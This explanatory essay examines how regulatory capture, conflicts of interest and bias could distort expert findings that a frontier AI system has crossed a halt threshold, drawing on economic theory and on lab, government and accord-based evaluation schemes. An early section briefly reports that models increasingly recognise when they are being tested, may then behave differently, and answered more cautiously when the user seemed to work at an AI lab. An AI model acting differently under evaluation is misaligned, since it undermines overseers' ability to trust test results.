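# Regulatory capture and conflicts of interest among experts judging frontier AI capability

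## Who judges frontier AI capability, and what capture and conflict of interest mean

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the best known. Many proposals for limiting the dangers of their work would let development continue until a system crosses some threshold, and then require a stop or pause. The threshold may be superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the human level across most intellectual work, or recursive self-improvement, where AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. Narrower thresholds concern a single dangerous skill, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. Each of these rules requires a stop or pause only once somebody concludes that a particular system has crossed the threshold. A *halt finding* is a conclusion of this kind, made by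 experts or officials, that creates a duty to stop or pause.

Few people have both the skill and the access to reach such a conclusion. Many of them have worked for a frontier lab, might work for one later, or need a lab's permission to examine the model. A finding against the lab could cost it billions of dollars. Regulators of drugs, pollutants, banks and company accounts have had a similar problem for decades, because the people who know an industry best tend to have ties to it.

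### The two errors

Experts can get a halt finding wrong in two ways. In a *missed crossing*, the system has passed the threshold but the experts conclude that it has not, or reach no conclusion, so the lab keeps building a system the rule was meant to stop. In a *false alarm*, the experts conclude that a system has crossed the threshold when it has not, so a company halts valuable work unnecessarily, perhaps while a less careful rival catches up. Given the same evidence, lowering the standard of proof reduces missed crossings but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

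In elementary decision theory, the standard of proof for a halt depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Let *p* be the probability that the system has crossed the threshold, *M* the loss from a missed crossing and *F* the loss from a false alarm. Halting has the lower expected loss when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the two errors are equally bad, the experts should call a halt once a crossing is more likely than not. If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, they should call a halt once the probability of a crossing exceeds 10%. Two honest experts can therefore agree on every test result and on *p* but disagree about the halt because they weigh the losses differently, so disagreement alone is no sign that either of them is biased.

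In practice experts will not agree on *p* either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. There is also some evidence that the tester's identity matters. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the nonprofit lab Transluce gave frontier models identical tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, though the average effects were small. Krywko also found no accepted standard for a rigorous AI audit. Evaluators still regard test results as some of the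 best evidence available, but interpreting them takes a lot of judgment.

### Who makes the judgment, and with what force

Labs make most threshold judgments today: they run their own tests, interpret the results and decide whether to release a model. Some have set up internal bodies to review that decision. OpenAI has a four-person safety committee led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who told Fortune (2025) that it can request delays to a model release until the company puts certain safeguards in place. Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit but is only an observer on the board of its for-profit company, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024. These arrangements put some distance between the committee and management, but the other three members are OpenAI directors, so the people who may ask for a delay also help govern the company that would bear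 its cost.

*Evaluators* are people or organisations outside the labs that test a lab's models or review its claims about them. For example, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what AI systems can do on their own, and the nonprofit SecureBio tests their knowledge of dangerous biology. Andrew Freedman, who runs another nonprofit, Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. An evaluator can publish a worrying result, or the lab can mention it in the report that accompanies a new model, but neither obliges the lab to act. *Embedded evaluators* work inside a lab with some of its employees' access, which lets them see more but gives them no power to stop anything. Anthropic announced the first such partnership in September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture, and Altman has said he is interested in a similar setup for OpenAI,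 according to NPR.

Governments have their own testers. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), respectively. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a survey of the early institutes, lists the absence of regulatory powers among their defining features. It also reports that critics worry the institutes' relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. Labs give the institutes early access to models by agreement. According to the newsletter Superintelligence, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to let CAISI evaluate models before deployment, and Microsoft signed a parallel agreement with the British institute.

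The most formal threshold judgment in American federal policy belongs to an intelligence agency. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and its text appears in the *Federal Register* under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, agencies build a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". This looks a good deal like a halt finding, since an official decides where a dangerous capability begins. What follows from it is much milder. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Outsiders also have trouble checking the process. On September 9, advocates of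 AI regulation and innovation policy wrote to the president, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), to ask him to publish the framework, which his administration had kept confidential. (ARI is the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.)

The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of experts who must meet independence rules. The panel can formally alert the European Commission that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The alert does not bind the developer, but the Commission can investigate, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a developer that fails to comply. In the United States, some states have started to involve auditors. An Illinois statute, SB 315, includes an audit requirement that begins in 2028. NPR's report that no law yet mandates third-party evaluation omits this statute.

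Another set of auditors comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the document. Each company undertakes to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) during training and deployment;
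- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
- partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator";
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The external auditor assesses only whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". A lab could therefore pass with a model far beyond any proposed halt threshold, as long as its monitoring had detected this. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the signatories named no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. They agreed instead to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and the companies together will write much of the standard that auditors apply.

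The accord is also voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although Trump called it morally binding. It may still have some indirect legal effect. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter argue in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that a signatory that breaks its commitments could face claims for unfair or deceptive practices, and that a publicly traded one could face action from the Securities and Exchange Commission if the breach made its public statements materially misleading. Such cases would punish a company for breaking its commitments, but they would not require it to stop when an auditor raised a concern.

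EU law comes closest to making a halt finding binding. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this power concerns the model's supply in the European market. A lab could in principle keep running a withdrawn model internally and train its successor. In the United States, neither the June order nor the September accord makes a halt finding binding, and the order expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The order leaves federal agencies' existing legal powers untouched, so a government might try to use an older statute in an emergency, but it would have to improvise, without an established procedure or designated judges.

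Even the wording of a threshold is open to influence. On the day of the accord, Trump signed a further order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter explain that, for now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, which covers a great deal of ordinary software. The president's science and technology assistant must propose a statutory definition by late November 2026, but only Congress can enact it. A future law that halted development at "super intelligence" would depend heavily on that definition, and a company with an interest in the outcome could try to influence the drafting long before any expert assessed a model.

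### A panel with billions of dollars at stake

OpenAI and its largest corporate investor, Microsoft, came close to creating a private version of the institution that halt proposals need. Their partnership had long allowed OpenAI to cut off Microsoft's commercial rights to its technology on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That definition is hard to apply in a contract dispute. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a December 2024 report in The Information that the two companies had agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI alone had the right to decide whether it had reached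 AGI, as Fortune (2025) noted when reporting on the companies' new agreement.

Under that agreement, an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI, as OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28 in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. A good deal of money depended on the panel's decision, because Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until verification or through 2030, whichever came first. Its access to models and products, which ran through 2032, no longer depended on the panel.

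On these terms, OpenAI stood to gain if the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft if it did not. The lab's incentive is the reverse in a halt finding, where a yes costs it money. The panel would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it could catch a false declaration but could not, on its own, catch a failure to declare. A panel with the same design would be a poor safeguard against a lab that had crossed a dangerous threshold and chose not to disclose it.

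Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed very little about how the panel would work. Edwards (2025), in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, reported that they had not named the members or said how they would be chosen. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* found no published criteria either, and OpenAI's announcement contained no rules on members' conflicts of interest. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether "independent" excluded, for example, a former employee with OpenAI shares.

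The panel has probably lapsed. On February 27, 2026, the companies jointly stated that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. On April 27, OpenAI announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026) that its revenue-share payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive and still runs through 2032. Willison and the technology site The Verge both read this as the end of the AGI clause. The inference is strong, because the main payment that depended on a verdict no longer does. But OpenAI did not mention the panel in the announcement, so it has not publicly confirmed that the panel is gone.

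### Capture, conflict, bias and corruption

Suppose an agency asks an expert whether a lab's new model has crossed a threshold, and the expert owns shares in the lab. The expert has a *conflict of interest*, a private interest that could influence a person's official or professional judgment, whether or not it does. If the expert interprets the lab's ambiguous results more favourably than the same results from another company, that is *bias*, a systematic lean in judgment that the expert may not be aware of. If the expert accepts payment from the lab for a favourable report, that is *corruption*, the knowing misuse of a position of trust for private gain.

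Suppose the agency then replaces this expert with someone who has no ties to the lab, but keeps using tests and definitions that the labs wrote, and its findings suit the labs year after year. This is *regulatory capture*, in which public decisions are steered, repeatedly or by design, towards a regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. It can happen without anyone taking a bribe or owning shares in a lab.

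Researchers who study AI policy use capture in much the same sense. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes it as industry co-opting a regulatory regime so that it puts private welfare ahead of public welfare. The researchers interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how this might happen in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions policymakers take up, nine named information management, and seven named cultural capture, in which officials come to share an industry's outlook because they admire its people. None of these three channels requires anyone to break the law. The interviews record experts' views of how influence works and do not measure its effect.

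Bias can also exist without any financial conflict. A researcher who has spent ten years warning that AI will soon become uncontrollable, or mocking that forecast, has a reputation at stake in whether it proves right. Financial interests do not always favour the lab under review, since an expert with shares in its main competitor might profit from a halt.

Saying that an expert has a conflict of interest describes their situation and doesn't accuse them of wrongdoing. A share register or an employment contract can establish the conflict before the expert has seen any test results. Bias in a particular judgment is far harder to prove, because whether a model crossed the threshold may stay in dispute for years and the expert may sincerely deny being biased. Officials can check for conflicts in advance but may never get proof of bias, so it is more practical to write rules about conflicts than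 to wait for that proof.

METR has disclosed a conflict of interest without admitting fault. According to NPR, it said that working with unreleased models and using AI companies' products for free give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR added that it otherwise takes no payment from those companies or their employees and keeps control of its research methods. Both statements can be true, and neither shows whether the incentive has ever softened a finding.

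## How the cost of a halt can bend an expert judgment

For half a century, economists have studied how the money at stake in a regulatory decision affects the people making it. Many of their examples come from trucking, airlines and electricity, where regulators set prices and decided which firms could enter a market. In a halt finding, too, a few people make a judgment that could cost a company a great deal. Economists' theories differ on how that cost influences the judgment, so they predict different errors.

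### A few large losers and many small winners

Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and have it designed and run mainly for their own benefit. For most of the twentieth century, most economists thought that governments regulated industries to correct market failures such as monopoly. One of Stigler's examples was the American quota on oil imports, which by his figures cost the country at least $5 billion a year. Each voter paid a small part of this, and learning about it would have taken more effort than it was worth. Each oil company had far more at stake, so it could afford to finance campaigns and persuade politicians.

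Suppose a halt would cost a lab's owners $140 billion and spare the world an expected loss ten times as large. Spread over eight billion people, the benefit comes to about $175 each. The lab will pay lawyers and scientists to contest the finding that would trigger the halt, while hardly anyone will spend a week defending it. By Stigler's reasoning, missed crossings should therefore be more common than false alarms. This reasoning is weaker if people believe a crossing could kill them, because their personal stake is no longer small. Even then, one person's effort changes very little, and everyone can hope somebody else will do the work.

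Stigler also thought any industry with enough political power would try to keep new competitors out. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks, which had begun to take business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. A capability threshold is also a technical limit, and a leading lab might welcome one that stopped its rivals' models but not its own.

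Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies Stigler's argument to AI and expects large incumbents to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried instead that industry influence would leave AI rules too weak or prevent them altogether. Both concerns could apply to the same company, because a lab has reason to resist a finding against its own model and to encourage one against a competitor's. The direction of the pressure therefore depends partly on whose model the experts are examining.

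Stigler's trucking data also suggest that no single industry dictated the rules. States with many farm trucks set looser weight limits, which he put down to the power of farmers. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned this kind of balancing into a model. An official wants to maximise net political support, *V*:

*V* = *nf* − (*N* − *n*)*h*

Here *N* is the number of voters, *n* the number who gain from a policy, *f* the probability that a gainer supports the official and *h* the probability that a loser opposes the official. Take an invented example with 1,000 voters, of whom 100 gain. If a modest favour leads 90% of the gainers to support the official and 5% of the losers to oppose the official, the official is ahead by 90 − 45 = 45 votes. A bigger favour might win over 95% of the gainers but lead 12% of the losers to oppose the official, who would then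 be behind by 108 − 95 = 13 votes. The official therefore stops well short of what the favoured group would like. Peltzman concluded that even a group that received all the benefits of regulation would get less than it could have arranged for itself, and that officials would usually serve more than one interest.

Peltzman's model suggests that officials would respond to a halt finding with a compromise. If experts reported that a system had crossed a capability threshold, an official might order a short pause, exempt products already on sale or ask for another round of tests. The compromise would shift if the public became more worried, for example after a serious accident. The model describes people who need political support, so it fits the experts less well than the officials who appoint them and act on their findings.

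Peltzman's essay in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), describes how far such a balance can shift. In 1971 he sat on a White House committee that wanted to deregulate railways and trucking. Gerald Ford, then House minority leader, told the committee that truckers and their union had frightened too many members, and the plan failed. By 1975 inflation was high, a bankrupt railway was costing the government billions, and Ford, now president, made deregulation a priority. Within five years Congress had enacted everything on the committee's list.

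Peltzman also conceded in the essay that Stigler's theory poorly explains how regulation begins, because industries often resist new rules. The theory better explains what happens once an agency exists and the industry has to deal with it. Labs may therefore oppose the creation of a power to halt them, and later take a close interest in how the government defines the threshold and whom it appoints to apply it.

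### Paying an expert to keep quiet

Stigler thought it pointless to preach to commissioners who favoured the railways, and wanted to change what they gained by doing so. To work out how large a reward would keep an official honest, one has to specify what the official knows and what the firm would pay to keep it quiet. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) specifies both by extending Tirole's 1986 model of collusion.

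Their model has three parties: Congress, a regulatory agency and a firm with a monopoly. The firm knows whether its costs are naturally low or high, but Congress does not, so a low-cost firm can pose as a high-cost one and keep the difference as extra profit. The agency investigates and, with some probability, discovers the firm's true costs. Otherwise it learns nothing. It can prove what it has found or pretend to have found nothing, but it cannot invent a result. If it discovers that the firm's costs are low, the firm would pay it up to the whole of the extra profit to stay silent.

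Laffont and Tirole thought that bribes were uncommon and that the hope of a later job with the firm was a more pervasive influence on officials. A firm can also cultivate friendships with officials, refrain from criticising the agency in public, or help the campaigns of politicians who have influence over it. All of these transfer value inefficiently, so the firm must spend more than $1, say 1 + *k* dollars, to give the agency something worth $1. The extra cost comes partly from the risk of legal sanctions and partly from officials' reluctance to betray the public.

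To apply the model to a halt finding, replace the agency with an expert who has evidence of a crossing, and the firm with a lab that would lose *S* if the expert reported it. The argument then has four steps:

1. The lab will spend up to *S* to prevent the report.
2. A favour that costs the lab *T* is worth only *λT* to the expert, where *λ* is 1/(1 + *k*) and so lies below 1. The largest favour worth offering is therefore worth *λS* to the expert.
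3. An expert who conceals the crossing gains up to *λS* but faces an expected penalty *D*, which is the probability of exposure multiplied by what exposure would cost.
4. An expert who reports the crossing receives *R*, a reward on top of ordinary pay. Reporting is at least as attractive as concealment if *R* ≥ *λS* − *D*, which rearranges to *R* + *D* ≥ *λS*.

Laffont and Tirole don't use a separate *D* because they include the risk of legal sanctions in the cost of a favour. Separating the penalty makes it easier to see what a government could change, but *λ* must then exclude that risk to avoid counting it twice.

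The numbers in this example are all assumptions. Investors value a lab at $1.4 trillion, and a halt finding would reduce that by 10%, so *S* is $140 billion. Favours are so inefficient that the lab must spend $10,000 to give the expert something worth $1, so *λ* is 0.0001. Then *λS* is $14 million, and the reward and the expected penalty must total at least that much. Each $100 billion change in the valuation changes this minimum by $1 million.

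Suppose that concealment carries a 5% chance of exposure, and that exposure would cost the expert $20 million in fines and lost earnings. *D* is then $1 million, and the reward for reporting would have to be $13 million. A public body would struggle to justify that payment, which would also give the expert a strong motive to raise false alarms, since finding no crossing would earn nothing. Laffont and Tirole avoid this problem because the agency in their model cannot fabricate evidence. AI test results leave much more room for interpretation, so rewarding one particular answer would be dangerous.

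The model's main remedy is to reduce the stakes. Congress gives the firm weaker incentives to cut costs, so the firm has less extra profit to hide and the agency costs less to keep honest. A government could similarly attach milder consequences to a first finding, such as a short pause and a second review. If that reduced the lab's loss from 10% of its value to 1%, the required $14 million would fall to $1.4 million. But a short pause would protect the public less if the system really has crossed the threshold.

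In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress prevents all collusion, so nobody pays a bribe, but society is still worse off than if collusion were impossible. The firm works less hard at cutting costs, and Congress has to pay the agency extra. Laffont and Tirole compare collusion to the tip of an iceberg, whose larger, hidden part is the rules designed to prevent it. So a record with no bribes would not show that the possibility of bribery had done no harm, because legislators might have weakened the halt rule in advance to prevent bribes.

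### Who gains from silence

An agency that can conceal evidence but cannot invent it is useful only to groups that gain from concealment. Laffont and Tirole illustrate this with consumers and environmentalists. Consumers want the firm to produce more, which in the model requires a well-informed Congress, so they have no reason to pay the agency to hide evidence, and no influence over it. Environmentalists want less production because it pollutes, and a poorly informed Congress orders less from a high-cost firm. They would pay the agency to hide evidence that costs are high, just as the firm would pay it to hide evidence that they are low, so the two pressures add up. The journal version, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), keeps the conclusion that a group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, meaning regulation in which Congress knows much less than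 the industry.

This result transfers only partly to a halt. Laffont and Tirole assume here that society cannot do without the firm's product, and they warn that if Congress could shut the firm down, stronger environmentalists might well hurt it. A halt finding does shut something down, so pressure from labs and pressure from their opponents may not always reinforce each other.

The point about silence does transfer, so the default rule matters. If a lab may continue unless experts prove that its system has crossed the threshold, silence helps the lab, and a rival that wants a halt gains nothing from it. If the lab must stop unless experts prove that the system is below the threshold, the lab needs a report and the rival benefits from silence. Changing the default changes who has a reason to pay for concealment, but it does not remove the risk of bias. Real experts can also exaggerate, and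 under the second rule a lab might look for one willing to give an unjustified all-clear.

### What a halt might cost a lab

A lab's valuation reflects the profits that investors expect over many years, and most halts would destroy only part of that value. If a halt delayed all of a lab's future profits by six months, and investors discounted future money at 10% a year, the lab's value would fall by just under 5%, or about $65 billion on a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The loss would be smaller if the lab had to stop only training new models and could keep selling existing ones. It could be larger if competitors continued and took the lab's customers.

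Announcing a halt would lower the share price by less if investors already thought one was likely, because the price would already reflect that risk. Investors would also learn from a finding of superintelligence that the lab had built an extraordinarily capable system, and if they expected the halt to be brief, the lab's shares might even rise. A permanent halt could lower the price by far more than 10%, especially if investors had paid mainly for models that did not yet exist.

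The table gives *λS*, the amount that the expert's reward and expected penalty must together reach, for several assumed losses and values of *λ*.

| Assumed fall in a $1.4 trillion valuation | Loss to the lab (*S*) | *λ* = 0.00001 | *λ* = 0.0001 | *λ* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $14 billion | $140,000 | $1.4 million | $14 million |
| 10% | $140 billion | $1.4 million | $14 million | $140 million |
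| 50% | $700 billion | $7 million | $70 million | $700 million |

The largest figure is 5,000 times the smallest, so the model cannot be used to estimate how much it would take to keep an actual expert honest. In the model, *λ* matters as much as the size of the loss, and *λ* is very hard to estimate. A lab that hires a former examiner gets useful work in return, so the net cost of the favour may be small and *λ* much higher than for a gift. A job offer may also be innocent, which makes it harder to punish.

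*λS* is an upper limit on what a favour could be worth to the expert. A large stake is a good reason to look for favours, but it is not evidence that anyone offers them. Managers at the lab who offered one would risk prosecution, a scandal and the departure of employees who disapproved, and an expert who refused could publish the offer. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that Laffont and Tirole's later book on the theory contains no empirical test of it.

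The expert may also value a reputation for honesty more than anything the lab could offer. In the model, lost reputation is part of *D*. If exposure would destroy a career worth $20 million, the probability of exposure would have to reach 70% before reputation alone outweighed a favour worth $14 million. That probability is hard to reach when specialists may argue for years over whether the system had crossed the threshold. For a favour worth $1.4 million, a 7% chance would be enough. Some experts would also refuse any sum because they think concealing a danger is wrong. Laffont and Tirole allow for this through the official's concern for public service, which makes favours less valuable to the official.

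### Missing evidence and shared outlooks

Laffont and Tirole treat the probability that the agency discovers the truth as fixed, and suggest that the agency's budget for investigations determines it. A frontier lab may be able to lower that probability by limiting experts' access. Suppose honest experts would detect eight crossings in ten with full access, but only four with limited access. Limiting access would triple the missed crossings, from two in ten to six, without anyone accepting a favour. The lab would have benefited from *information capture*, in which an overseer depends on the party it oversees for the evidence and concepts it needs to decide.

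Wei and colleagues use the term "information capture" for any attempt by companies to shape what policymakers know. One method is to overload policymakers with information, for which they cite the legal scholar Wendy Wagner. A lab could comply with every request by delivering thousands of pages of test logs a few days before the experts had to report. The experts might then say truthfully that they could not reach a conclusion. Under a rule that lets development continue by default, this would have the same effect as a finding that the model was safe. Information capture should therefore produce many inconclusive reports and increase missed crossings more than false alarms. If the default were a halt, withholding information would work against the lab.

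Wei and colleagues also draw on another legal scholar, James Kwak, who describes three routes to cultural capture. Experts may see themselves as belonging to the same group as the people they assess, have close personal ties with them, or admire them as people of higher status. In a halt decision, any of these could affect whose explanation of a strange test result an expert finds plausible. Banning gifts and making experts sell all their shares would not remove this influence, because it does not depend on payment. The influence could also work against the lab, since an expert whose friends and colleagues all expect an AI catastrophe might find the alarming explanation more convincing.

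Wei and colleagues call this kind of influence less clear-cut than the others, since a company may just be using existing social ties. That also makes the theory hard to test. If an evaluator and a lab's researchers agree, they may share a bias, or they may have trained in the same field and correctly recognised the same evidence.

### How an honest expert's standard can shift

The rule for calling a halt leaves room for bias even when experts have all the evidence and intend to report it truthfully. It calls for a halt once the probability of a crossing reaches *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm to society from a false alarm and *M* is the harm from a missed crossing. If *F* is 1 and *M* is 9, that threshold is 10%. An expert may also have something personal to lose, and may include it in the weighing without noticing.

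An evaluator may expect a mistaken halt to ruin her relationship with the lab. If she feels this as an extra loss of 2 from a false alarm, *F* rises from 1 to 3, and her threshold for advising a halt rises to 3/12, or 25%. If the tests then indicate a 15% probability of a crossing, she may report that figure accurately but advise against a halt. For society, continuing has an expected loss of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, while halting has an expected loss of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. Her advice makes society worse off, even though she has concealed nothing and can sincerely say that the evidence was too weak.

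The evaluator's relationship with the lab might recover if the halt proved justified, but shares would lose value after any halt, whether or not the system had crossed the threshold. If the extra loss of 2 follows every halt, halting is better for the expert only when 9*p* > (1 − *p*) + 2, where *p* is the probability of a crossing, so *p* must exceed 30%. Two private losses of the same size can therefore affect the expert's decision differently, depending on whether they also follow a justified halt.

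Personal interests can also lower the bar. An official who would be blamed for a disaster might weigh a missed crossing three times as heavily as society does. This raises *M* from 9 to 27 and lowers the bar from 10% to about 3.6%. At a probability of 5%, the official would call a halt, even though the expected social loss is 0.95 from halting and 0.45 from continuing.

An expert's estimate of the probability can shift too. Suppose an impartial reading of the tests gives 12%, but an expert who would prefer not to find a crossing puts it at 8%. Her estimate then falls below the 10% bar even if she weighs the two errors exactly as society does. Outsiders could hardly distinguish this bias from ordinary disagreement about difficult evidence.

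The rewards and penalties of the collusion model do little against either kind of shift, because they work by making concealment unprofitable and these experts conceal nothing. A government could deal with a shifted bar by setting *F* and *M* itself and asking the experts only for the probability. The experts' private losses would then play no formal part in the decision, although they could still bias the estimate.

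### What it takes to show capture

Because honest bias and deliberate influence can lead to the same finding, a finding that suits a lab is weak evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss think that scholars and commentators diagnose capture far too readily. They describe an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney expected the commission that regulated the railways to adopt the railways' point of view as it grew older. The letter is evidence only that one lawyer, possibly with an interest of his own, expected the railways to capture the commission, but writers have quoted it ever since as proof that they did.

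Carpenter and Moss say a claim of capture should meet three conditions. The first is an account of the public interest specific enough for others to dispute and possibly refute. The second is a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's. The third is intentional action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They set this standard high on purpose and accept that it may miss some real cases. The closest they found to a full demonstration in the United States was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not let any new airline onto the main routes since 1938. Even there, they had doubts about the evidence that the airlines had caused the policy.

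For halt findings, a government could supply the first element by publishing its threshold and its weights for the two errors before any tests began. The second would require comparisons between labs. It would be suspicious, for example, if a panel called halts at a 10% probability for most labs but repeatedly required 25% for one of them. To establish the third, investigators would need evidence, such as messages, job offers or appointments, that the favoured lab had worked to get this treatment. If an expert had inherited shares in the lab and unconsciously favoured it, the third element would be missing because the lab had done nothing, but a conflict-of-interest rule could still address the bias.

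Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does more good than having none, from strong capture, where the public would be better off abolishing or replacing it. Suppose an impartial panel would catch eight crossings in ten and a partly captured one catches five. If the alternative is no panel, the captured one still catches five crossings that would otherwise be missed, so closing it would be a mistake. But if the government trusted the panel and therefore dropped other precautions that would have caught six, the panel has made the public less safe. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not consider American AI policy captured as of early 2024, although many were uneasy about how much influence the industry already had.

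## Lobbying for and against a halt finding

Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, a claim that a lab captured a halt finding needs evidence that the lab acted to change it. For example, a lab can try to influence the wording of the threshold, the choice of tests, the appointment of the experts, their budget and the evidence they read. It can also ask politicians to overrule a finding it dislikes. Nearly all of this is legal, and much of it is hard to distinguish from useful advice.

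### One finding, from draft law to reversal

Suppose a legislature drafts a law requiring labs to stop training any system that can complete 50% of AI research tasks without human help. A panel of seven experts will decide by majority vote whether a system has crossed this threshold. One lab privately expects its next system to complete about 80%.

The lab first tries to change the wording. Its lobbyists argue that a 50% threshold would catch harmless coding assistants, and legislators raise it to 60%. Some of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies had similarly tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising the amount of computing power above which a model counts as advanced, and by widening an exemption for open-source models.

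The agency then has to turn "AI research tasks" into a list of tasks with a scoring rule. The lab proposes counting a task as failed if a person had to clarify the instructions, which lowers the system's expected score from 80% to 70%. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which it knows better than anyone and can produce more easily. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Labs may need that protection to warn each other about dangers, but it could also make it easier for them to agree on which tests to recommend.

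Next, the lab suggests appointing several academics who sincerely doubt that AI systems can do research unaided, and two of them get seats. The lab doesn't have to instruct them. Governments often ask for such suggestions. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology was looking for candidates for a national AI advisory committee.

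The panel had planned to run 200 tasks, but the legislature cuts its budget and it can afford only 20. If the system completes a share *p* of *n* tasks, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* at 70% and 200 tasks, the interval runs from about 64% to 76%, entirely above the 60% threshold. Cutting the number of tasks to 20 widens it to about 50% to 90%, so the panel can no longer rule out a true rate below the threshold, even though nobody has disputed any of the tests. Budgets can also shrink for reasons unrelated to AI. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported in October 2025 that the Trump administration had sent layoff notices to hundreds of employees of the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, and that a judge had temporarily blocked them. The newsletter did not connect the notices to lobbying by the labs.

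The lab now submits results from 500 of its own tasks, on which the system scored 55%. The panel cannot afford to rerun those tasks. Three members accept the lab's figures, while four trust the panel's tests and vote for a halt.

The lab has lost the vote, but it can still ask ministers to suspend the finding or legislators to raise the threshold to 75%. Under the original terms, the system would have scored 80% against a threshold of 50%. After the amendment, it would have scored 70% against 75%, so the lab could resume training it.

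In June 2026 the US government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns. It used export controls, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), and so adapted a power written for another purpose. The administration later lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, according to Kommersant's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article. Neither outlet explains the reversal. Anthropic may have fixed the problem, officials may have decided they overreacted, or lobbying may have worked. The rules for releasing new models then became one of the main subjects of AI lobbying in Washington.

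### What researchers have been able to count

Wei and colleagues' interviews with 17 experts are the most direct evidence on how companies try to influence AI policy. Fifteen of the experts named agenda-setting, 13 named direct advocacy such as private meetings and dinners, 10 named influence over academics, and seven named influence through the media. Only four named donations and gifts. One mentioned companies slowing down official procedures, and one mentioned them overloading officials with information. If these experts are right, a lab would influence a halt finding more by shaping the threshold and the tests than by giving anyone money.

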